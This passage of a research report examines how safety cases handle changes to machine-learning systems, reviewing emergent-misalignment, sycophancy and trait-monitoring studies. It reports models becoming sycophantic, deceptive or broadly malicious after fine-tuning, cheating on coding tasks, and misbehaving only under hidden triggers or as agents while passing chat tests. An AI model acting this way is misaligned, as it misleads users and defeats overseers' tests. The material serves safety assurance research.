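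Retraining usually belongs in the middle grade. The forklift formula would be unaffected, but a search for evidence about the model would return all of its test results, and the team would have to rerun the tests. The method therefore probably saves more work when the factory changes than when the model does. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that marks invalid evidence in red on the GSN diagram, but they did not report testing it on a retrained model.

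### Cârlan and colleagues: From the input space to the data

The 2021 review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima found no approach that handled changes to contextual assumptions. Cârlan and Gallina then worked on one part of this problem with Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch and Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer research organisation. Their 2022 paper, *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, deals with changes to a model's input space, the range of situations it may encounter. Their method traces such a change to the datasets and performance requirements that depend on it, then recommends how the safety engineer should handle the impact.

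They built the method into FASTEN, which fortiss' *Fasten* describes as an open-source environment that links safety cases to hazard lists, requirements and descriptions of the operational design domain. The links follow an idea in *Checkable Safety Cases*, by Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, which gives certain GSN elements a fixed type and connects them to engineering models. For example, a strategy that argues over all hazards is linked to the hazard list, and when someone adds a hazard, the software warns that the strategy needs another goal. This partly solves a problem that other tools left open, because the software can now point out a missing claim, although someone still has to discover the hazard.

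In Gauerhof's example, engineers discover that the detector performs worse for some pedestrian poses than for others, although nobody had listed pose as a relevant condition. They add pose to the operational design domain, and the software helps them trace the qualitative and quantitative effects on the rest of the argument.

Suppose, for illustration, that the detector must miss fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians in each pose, and the test set has only 40 crouching pedestrians. Even if the detector found all 40, the engineers could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 7 in 100 crouching pedestrians. They would need about 300, with no misses, to support the requirement. The old test results would still be accurate, but there would be too few of them to support the new claim.

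This covers steps 2 and 3 well, and the recommendations help with step 4. Cârlan and colleagues describe it as semi-automated and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes similar links that also run from a dataset back to the operational design domain, so developers can check whether the data still fit that domain.

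These links do not extend inside the model. If the engineers collect pictures of crouching pedestrians and retrain the detector, the links show which dataset changed and which requirement the new pictures support, but not whether the detector still recognises people who are standing up. Retraining therefore puts every earlier test result in doubt, which is the problem that transfer assurance addresses.

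### Transfer assurance

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. Current practice would therefore require engineers to repeat the whole of AMLAS and write a new safety case after every retraining. Picardi and colleagues want the work to be proportionate to the change. They take the idea from transfer learning, in which developers keep large parts of a model fixed and retrain only the rest. Engineers might likewise keep parts of the safety case fixed and reassess only the others.

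Their process has three stages. In the first, before the system enters service, engineers use AMLAS to develop the model and its safety case. They then check the evidence, assumptions, context and justifications for anything that a change in the world could make invalid, and design monitors to detect those changes. They also record why each monitor exists. For example, if the safety case for a speech recogniser refers to training data from adults, the engineers might add a monitor that detects children's voices.

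In another example, a model classifies objects correctly 87% of the time and meets the relevant kind of object once every 10 hours, so it would misclassify one about every 77 hours. If it started to meet such objects every 2 hours, it would misclassify one about every 15 hours, even though its accuracy had not changed. Picardi and colleagues suggest a monitor that counts how often the model predicts that kind of object, but this monitor would miss any objects the model fails to recognise.

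They acknowledge that the right answer is often hard to know while a system is running, so many of their other monitors rely on indirect signs. A car can use its GPS position to recognise that a 30 mph sign on a British motorway is probably a mistake. If a pedestrian disappears between two video frames, the detector has probably failed. Operators can also count emergency stops, since a rise may be an early sign of trouble. These monitors are probably the most useful addition to step 1, because engineers derive them systematically from the safety case.

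The next stage, change analysis, covers steps 2 to 4. It starts when a monitor raises an alert or a developer wants to improve the model. Engineers use the record of why the monitor exists to assess the effect on the safety case. Picardi and colleagues do not expect to automate this judgement, and they ask engineers to explain it in a report. Retraining may be unnecessary. For example, the operator could restrict the speech recogniser to adults, which corresponds to Kelly and McDermid's question about restricting the context.

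If the model does need retraining, engineers choose the retraining method together with the assurance work. Developers usually choose a training method for its cost or accuracy, but here they also consider how much of the safety case it would damage. In the terms of the 1999 process, they look for a repair with few side effects.

In the last stage, redevelopment, the developers retrain the model and the engineers repeat only the relevant parts of AMLAS. If the model must recognise a new subclass of object, for instance, the team might collect a small dataset and relabel some of the old data. The engineers would have to show that the new data are appropriate and the labels accurate, but Picardi and colleagues suggest they may not need to reassess historical data or the "frozen" portions of the model. New evidence can bring new assumptions, so the engineers also update the monitors before the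 system returns to service.

Picardi and colleagues proposed all of this without testing it, and they acknowledge several gaps. It is still hard to identify which factors matter in complicated surroundings, and there is no guidance on whether to collect new data, label subclasses or restrict the system's use. They also do not yet have "a strategy for partial assurance of incrementally learnt models", which the redevelopment stage requires. Engineers can use the process to tell when they need such a strategy, but it does not describe how the strategy would work.

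### Whether frozen layers keep behaviour fixed

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. If developers freeze a layer, retraining does not change its weights. Given the same picture, frozen early layers produce exactly the same numbers as before, provided the developers also freeze any running averages the layers use to rescale their inputs.

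The network's decisions can still change, because the retrained layers may use the frozen layers' outputs differently. Suppose the frozen layers of a pedestrian detector produce two numbers between 0 and 1, *a* for an upright outline and *b* for visible limbs. The final layer combines them into a score, and the detector reports a pedestrian if it is above zero. The old score is 2*a* + *b* − 2, and retraining on crouching pedestrians changes it to *a* + 2*b* − 2.

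| Pedestrian | *a* | *b* | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching in the open | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.4 (missed) | 0.3 (detected) |
| Standing behind a parked car | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 (detected) | −0.5 (missed) |

The retraining fixes the original fault but creates a new one, even though the frozen layers work exactly as before. If the engineers tested only crouching pedestrians, they would not find the new fault.

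Freezing lets developers limit how much the score can change, at least if they retrain only the final layer. In the example, the change is *b* − *a*, which is never more than 1 in either direction. This limit guarantees continued detection only for pedestrians with an old score above 1, and there are none because the old score cannot exceed 1. If the developers instead changed the score only slightly, to 1.9*a* + 1.1*b* − 2, it could move by at most 0.1, and every pedestrian with an old score above 0.1 would still be detected. But the crouching pedestrian's score would rise only from −0.4 to −0.33, so the detector would still miss them.

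A real network produces many more numbers, so developers have a better chance of finding an update that handles both pedestrians, though they would still have to test whether it does. Freezing layers may reduce the work of assessing data and training, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of the model's earlier abilities.

Partial assurance can still be useful, because rerunning an existing set of test pictures usually takes far less effort than collecting and labelling them. If engineers can show that the old test set is suitable for the retrained component, they could repeat every test and save most of the effort. They would keep the safety case's requirements, old data and test design, and replace all of its test results.

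### Attempts to limit the rework since 2023

Several later projects automate parts of this process. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes software for automated driving systems that works out which goals a change affects and repeats the verification for those it affects directly. If the result is unchanged, the software may not need to repeat verification for the goals that depend on it. This helps decide where damage stops, but it would seldom help with a retrained model if the result is a full test report, since at least one figure will probably differ. It would help more if the result is only whether the model met its target.

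*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) concentrates on planning the repair. While designing an autonomous system, engineers identify the goals whose evidence may need replacing and label each with the estimated cost. After a change, they reopen the affected goals and rank them by cost and importance to safety. They then decide whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

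For models that developers retrain repeatedly, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers an argument pattern that compares each version with the previous one. The evidence includes tests for lost abilities, trends in incidents and a way to go back to the previous version. This avoids proving the whole case again, but small losses can accumulate. If a detector finds 95% of pedestrians and each version may be one percentage point worse than the one before, the detector could find only 85% after ten updates without failing a comparison. Engineers can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed limit.

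The gap that Picardi and colleagues described seems to remain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that engineers may need to reassess only the updated component if it still meets its interface contract, which is the set of guarantees it provides to the rest of the system. But the paper presents the rules for deciding this as still to be developed. Engineers would also need evidence that a retrained model meets the contract, and most of that evidence would come from testing the model again.

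### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA, the US medical-device regulator, has taken a different approach. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company that applies to sell an AI-enabled device can submit a plan for changing it later. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and validate them, and what effect they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, the idea goes back to a 2019 FDA discussion paper.

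*Predetermined Change Control Plans* lists retraining on new data to improve performance as one of the usual changes, and recommends that companies set the acceptance criteria beforehand. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that such a plan does not allow a device to learn on its own, take on new uses or swap its model freely.

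In Kelly and McDermid's terms, the company chooses the repair (step 4) before anything has gone wrong (step 1). Setting the criteria beforehand guards against confirmation bias, just as writing down a limit before the reactor's new timing analysis would. Although FDA plans are not GSN safety cases, engineers could use the same approach in a GSN safety case by attaching the permitted changes and limits to the goals they affect.

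One such plan has produced published results. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans. The new version adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines its output with that of the original model. The study ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

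| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The company had agreed beforehand that the new version could be at most ten percentage points worse on either measure, and the new version passed easily. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients and disagreed on ten. The percentages correspond to three more correct answers among patients with the disease and three more among the others, so the new version must have corrected eight of the old version's mistakes and made two new ones, even though it contained the original model intact. The averages alone would not reveal the new mistakes.

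Fibresolve also shows a more reliable way to keep behaviour fixed. If a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients, the software uses only the old model. The old evidence still applies directly to these cases because the same model makes the whole decision.

The study is evidence that a company can update a device under an agreed plan and check the result against the original. The evidence is limited because some of the authors work for the manufacturer, Imvaria, and only 83 of the patients had the disease. The ten-point margin is also generous for software that found fewer than half of the patients with the disease. The plan adds some protection by requiring the new version to meet the original device's targets of identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease and ruling it out in more than 80% of the others.

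European law allows something similar. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, unless the provider defined and documented the change in advance. The law does not specify how detailed the definition has to be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that such plans have a more basic limit because they cover only changes a company can anticipate when it applies, and that companies often cannot anticipate changes to innovative devices.

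Agreeing a repair in advance also does not help anyone notice that a device needs it. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a model's gradual decline because the decline is not a reportable event. Regulators therefore have the same difficulty noticing gradual change as the railway whose drivers slowly learned to cancel the buzzer.

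## 2025–2026: Evidence on how widely retraining changes a language model

A company that plans a device update for the FDA and an engineer who writes "no impact" on a goal structure both rely on facts about what a change does. In Kelly and McDermid's examples, these facts are easy to accept. A flaw in a timing tool affects the results of that tool. It is less obvious what retraining does to a language model, a trained model that generates text. The 1999 process works as intended only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

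1. Does someone know what changed? Engineers cannot mark a challenge in step 2 unless they can say what is different.
2. Do the effects stay within a part of the behaviour that someone can name? Tracing damage in step 3 saves work only if most of the argument escapes it.
3. Can an engineer judge that the rest is untouched? Every "no impact" note depends on this.
4. Does a repair have limited side effects? Otherwise the rounds of damage and repair may never end.

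In most of the relevant experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model on a narrow dataset they had built to cause harm, so the results show what retraining can do. Less is public about ordinary updates, which developers make to improve a model. OpenAI had to withdraw one of the best-documented of these updates.

### What OpenAI knew about the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about a day.

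OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that the company had a good record of what went into the update. Its developers test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them and evaluate the result. This update was meant to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

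Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below a frank one, and each of three new signals scores it 1.2 points above. The frank answer still wins by 1.8 points with one new signal and by 0.6 with two, but the flattering answer wins by 0.6 with all three.

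| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

OpenAI therefore knew what it had changed in the training but not how this had affected the model's behaviour. A safety case makes claims about behaviour, so a list of training changes would not have shown an engineer which part of the argument to mark as challenged.

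The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured ratings and preferences, and the update had trained the model partly on ratings. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, the same bias affects both the training and the trial. The trial shared a source of error with the change it was meant to check, so the trial and the tests formed a less diverse argument, in GSN terms, than they appeared to.

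The expert testers did notice something, but OpenAI gave more weight to good quantitative results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". An engineer who dismisses a potential impact too quickly makes a similar mistake. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and a specific test might well have caught the change. A change in behaviour that nobody has thought to test for is harder to catch.

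### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that retraining can affect a model beyond the trained task is *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025 by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humanity, according to Kaplan (2026) in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones.

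According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational, which makes the result harder to dismiss. A reviewer who checked only the code would find the same flaws in the educational dataset as in the harmful one.

The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the best-known result used eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting answers. About 20% of answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

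Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. In each area, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. The wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for wrong answers.

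Suppose a company has a safety case for a chatbot, with one goal for car advice and another for the treatment of users in distress. The company retrains the chatbot and later finds errors in the new car data. An engineer would put a cross on the evidence for car advice and trace the damage up to the top goal. If damage spreads only upwards, the goal about users in distress is not flagged, although the retraining may have undermined it too. The literal 1999 rules, which flag the whole argument after any challenge, would be more accurate here.

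### Where the effect does not appear

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They trained each model twice with different random seeds and scored its completions of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

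Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned than their controls both times, and three more did so once. The two that did so both times were the largest instruction-trained models in the study, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. GPT-4o also showed the effect again. For most models, training on insecure code therefore led to roughly the same broader behaviour as training on secure code.

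Retraining on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned. Some of this may be ordinary learning rather than a surprising side effect, because the test questions were about harm and safety, which reckless medical advice already involves.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, addressed this by removing test questions from the same subject area as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, with a control for 12 of them that paired the same prompts with good answers. Their measure of a behaviour's increase is

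*shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).*

If a model deceives in 60% of the relevant answers before fine-tuning and 77% after, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. The average shift over eight behaviours and all the datasets ranged from 0.565 for one model to 0.001 for another, while the controls stayed near zero.

Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. The two studies may not conflict, because their largest model had 70 billion weights, below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect for code. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and the model with the largest shift lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score.

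Most of these studies used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's original weights and training a small set of additional ones. The aim of transfer assurance is to reuse evidence about the frozen parts of a model, but in these experiments, freezing them did not confine the effects of fine-tuning. The model with a shift of 0.001 is a possible exception. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA barely reached some of its layers, so its shift may have been small because fine-tuning changed less of how it works.

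Retraining therefore does not always change a model widely, but engineers cannot safely assume that the change will be narrow. The extent depends on the model, the data and the length of training, and engineers would usually have to test the retrained model to find out.

### Why a clean test result may not mean "no impact"

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code. On average across the models, the misalignment rate was 0.00 on the eight well-known questions, but discrimination shifted by 0.18 on a separate test. An engineer who runs a standard set of questions after retraining and finds no misalignment could therefore be wrong to record that the other claims are unaffected.

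The score is also a poor guide to which behaviour has changed. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The rates did track the overall size of the change fairly well, so they are useful as a warning but poor for tracing damage to particular claims.

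Kaplan found a different way a change can stay hidden. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. He then tested whether the models sought more resources, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. To check the method, he compared two samples from the same unchanged model and found no difference, as expected.

One of the models can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers were as well behaved as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data were harmful. They were worse only when the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

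In a safety case, the reasoning setting is therefore a context element. If an operator switches reasoning off to save money, the change challenges every claim that relies on tests with reasoning on. Engineers can trace those challenges only if the author recorded the setting, as with the train drivers' response to the buzzer.

Kaplan's method also suggests a better way to write a "no impact" note. The method could detect shifts of a few percentage points, and when it found none, he could calculate how large a shift it might have missed. An engineer could then write, "We found no rise of more than three percentage points in these behaviours, with reasoning on and off." This is a weaker claim than "no impact", but a later reader can check it.

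### What ordinary updates change

Few of these results transfer directly to ordinary updates, because developers do not normally train on data they know to be harmful. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe, though usually by less. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that, for one model, the share of attacks that produced unsafe answers rose from 1.5% to almost 100% within 20 passes through a harmful dataset. Longer training on mathematics and code also made the models in the study less safe, but the decline was milder.

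*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined full version updates in five pairs of open models, each an older and a newer version from the same family. The newer versions were on average 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate across questions, mathematics and programming, but each got some things wrong that its predecessor had got right. In one example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version named the howler monkey.

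On one set of programming problems, each older model solved between 43 and 125, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those, which was at least 8% in every pair.

Sheng and Lu then looked for a signal that would identify the lost answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence ranked a lost answer as riskier than a kept one 82% to 85% of the time if they already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which an operator would often lack, the figure fell to 59% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other signals worked better for programming and harder mathematics, but none worked reliably for every task and update.

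These pairs are only an approximate guide to retraining. In at least two of them, the newer model's layers have a different size, so the developers cannot have just continued training the old weights. The tests also measure correct answers, not harmful behaviour. Still, they show that an update that improves average performance can undermine a claim about a specific ability, even without bad training data.

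A company that uses someone else's model may not know when that model is updated. Kaplan describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers compared versions of Anthropic's Claude models by hand. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, but some versions broke the required output format on other tasks. One model wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the service, although models can also answer differently by chance. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which answers from the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively.

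### Predicting the effects from inside the model

Several research groups have tried to detect or predict broad changes by looking at a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. If they succeed, engineers could trace the effects of retraining without testing every behaviour.

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between a model's activations when its answers show a trait, such as sycophancy, and its activations when they do not. The researchers can measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along this vector. An engineer could use this measurement to connect a change in the weights to a named behaviour, and so to a claim in the safety argument.

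Wang and colleagues did something similar without choosing the traits first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features people can often interpret. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after bad-advice training and strengthened each one to see which caused misalignment. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

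They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also say other harmful things. This could explain why framing insecure code as educational prevented the effect, since a teacher may show flawed code to a class without meaning harm. The explanation is only partial, because different datasets activated different features and produced different kinds of misbehaviour.

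The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already noticeably more active with 5% bad data. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on their main misalignment test but behaved more deceptively in other tests.

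Newer work supports parts of this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, controlled misalignment through individual features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven trait directions in four small models. Their monitor missed 1.8% of the harmful cases and raised false alarms for 2.0% of the harmless ones when tested on 468 saved copies from held-out datasets.

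The monitor's usefulness at those error rates depends on how often retraining is harmful. If 1 in every 100 runs is harmful, then in 10,000 runs the monitor would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag 198, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Engineers would still save a lot of work, because they would have to investigate only about 300 runs.

There are three more serious limits:

- A direction from one dataset may not work for another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rose. Removing the model's own direction reduced it.
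- Large internal movement does not prove harm. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could also move a model a long way, although the pattern across the seven traits still separated the two cases.
- Someone needs access to the model's internals, which a company that merely rents a model does not have.

Wang and colleagues add that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and compared the model before and after a brief period of training. The experiments suggest that engineers can sometimes predict the effects of deliberate, narrow fine-tuning, but they do not show that anyone could have predicted the GPT-4o update's sycophancy from its combination of individually sensible changes.

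### How easily further training reverses the damage

In some experiments, repair seems to take very little training. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment on their main test fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

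However, in other tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level within 180 steps. The model that Wang and colleagues repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one they repaired with secure code. Training on a different subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour while leaving more of the original fault in place.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned how quick the repair is. They trained one model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the apparent quick repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They tested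 only one model, so the result may not hold for others, but it shows that a repair can seem to work for a superficial reason.

Schreiber and Goldstein prefer to prevent misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven cases where insecure code caused misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill the model was learning. When models were trained on reckless medical advice, no stopping point achieved both. Early stopping also requires a test that detects the misalignment.

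A repair can also hide a fault instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers studied three common remedies:

- mixing the harmful data with harmless data;
- training the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless examples;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction.

After any of the three remedies, a model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave broadly when a prompt contained a certain trigger, which was hard to guess beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the remedies also reduced how often a trigger worked. But if engineers redrew the goal structure after such a remedy, they would attach accurate test results to a claim that was false in some situations.

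Kaplan describes a similar result from Anthropic, where in 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned in unrelated ways. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. After such retraining, a safety case with separate goals for chat and agent work would need separate evidence for each goal.

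### Side effects of the repair itself

Repairs can disturb behaviour that worked before. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model in several ways to reduce its misbehaviour in conversations where it was repeatedly rejected. When tested on the same conversations, every fine-tuned version misbehaved less than the original, one by 16.3 percentage points.

Only two of the methods also reduced the additional misbehaviour that rejection caused, by 12.5 and 18.7 points, but both damaged the model's error correction. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, the repairs that best supported the challenged claim also challenged another claim. A team that tested only misbehaviour would probably have chosen one of these two methods.

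Inoculation prompting can also have unwanted effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an experiment outside emergent misalignment in which the method made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

A later update can also partly undo an earlier repair. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), researchers trained models not to let certain cues in a prompt sway their answers, then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instruction data. After the fine-tuning, the models followed the cues more often, and those based on Google's Gemma lost 19% to 45% of the earlier improvement.

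The researchers also gave the original, unrepaired model the same harmless training, and it followed cues more often too. After they subtracted this increase, the Gemma repairs had lost no more than random variation between training runs could explain. The later fine-tuning therefore probably raised cue following in general, and the repair was not unusually fragile. An engineer who retested only the repaired model would have seen the same decline and might have replaced a repair that was working.

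## The process applied to a retrained language model in 2026

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable AI models could usefully write safety cases, each tied to "a given operational context". If that context includes a particular version of the model, every round of retraining changes the context. A small invented argument can show how much of a safety case retraining puts in doubt, compared with a faulty test or a new safeguard.

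### An invented argument about cyber risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The template uses Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation with simpler symbols than GSN. The developer first specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then tries to show that the model cannot raise this person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

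This is an inability argument, so the claim must hold "even absent any safeguards". The invented example keeps this argument as one route to the top goal and adds a second route, through safeguards, that the template does not have.

- **G1:** The chatbot service poses no unacceptable cyber risk. [C1: model version 1.0]
  - **S1:** Strategy of arguing by two routes, each sufficient alone.
    - **G2:** Without safeguards, the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
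      - **Sn1:** Capability tests.
      - **Sn2:** Expert red-teaming.
    - **G3:** The safeguards prevent users from obtaining harmful help. [C2: output filter version 1.0]
      - **G4:** The model answers fewer than 2% of harmful cyber requests. **Sn3:** Refusal tests.
      - **G5:** The output filter blocks the harmful answers that the model does give. **Sn4:** Output-filter tests.
      - **G6:** Users can reach the model only through the output filter. **Sn5:** Access audit.

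The capability tests are 40 hacking exercises. In each one, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer, and a program called the scorer checks the string. Apprentices solved 20 exercises on average. The company set a lower limit of 15 for the model, which solved 8. In the red-teaming, security experts spent two weeks trying to carry out attacks with the model's help. Both groups of testers switched off the output filter and used prompts that got past the model's refusals.

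The refusal tests consist of 300 harmful requests, and the model refused every one. The output filter is a separate program that reads each answer and blocks harmful ones, and its tests measure how many harmful answers it catches. For the access audit, engineers looked for any account or connection that would let someone use the model without the filter.

The argument has twelve goals, strategies and solutions in total, plus two context elements. The counts below use the narrower reading of the 1999 rules, in which a loss of support spreads only upwards, and exclude the element marked with the cross.

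### A bug in the scorer

A developer notices that the scorer rejects a correct string if the model puts a full stop after it. The scorer therefore counts some solved exercises as failures, and the true score may be higher than 8. The fault is in the evidence, so the engineers put a cross on Sn1.

The damage could spread to G2, S1 and G1. The engineers clear S1 and G1 because the safeguards route is enough on its own and none of its tests used the scorer. They write this reason on the diagram. They leave G2 in doubt because, although the red-teaming still supports it, the experts tried only the attacks they had time for.

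The engineers correct the scorer and rerun it on the model's saved answers, so the model does not have to attempt the exercises again. They also check whether this repair challenges anything else, mainly by asking whether other tests use the same scorer. The corrected score is 11. Working down from the top, they keep the wording of G1, S1 and G2, and change Sn1 to cite the new results.

The reactor's timing tool had the same kind of flaw, an error in the measurement rather than in the system, and the corrected figure there also stayed within its margin. A score of 17 would have been evidence against G2, and the engineers would probably have had to drop the inability route.

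### A replaced output filter

Next, the company replaces its output filter with a faster one that runs on different servers. The engineers put a cross on C2. Since C2 is context for G3, the rules flag G3 and the six elements below it, then S1 and G1 above it, for a total of nine.

The engineers can clear four of these elements. The refusal tests recorded the model's own answers before any filter processed them, so G4 and Sn3 still hold. The inability route can support S1 and G1, because its tests never used the filter.

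The remaining five are G3, G5, G6, the filter tests and the access audit. The audit is the least obvious. The auditors had traced every connection to the old filter, and a forgotten connection might now reach the model without passing through the new one. If the filter version had been attached to G5 instead of G3, the rules would not have flagged the audit.

The repair takes fairly little work. The engineers can feed the model's saved harmful answers to the new filter and count how many it catches, then audit the new connections. They can keep the old filter running until they finish. When they redraw the argument, every goal keeps its wording, C2 refers to version 2.0, and Sn4 and Sn5 cite the new results.

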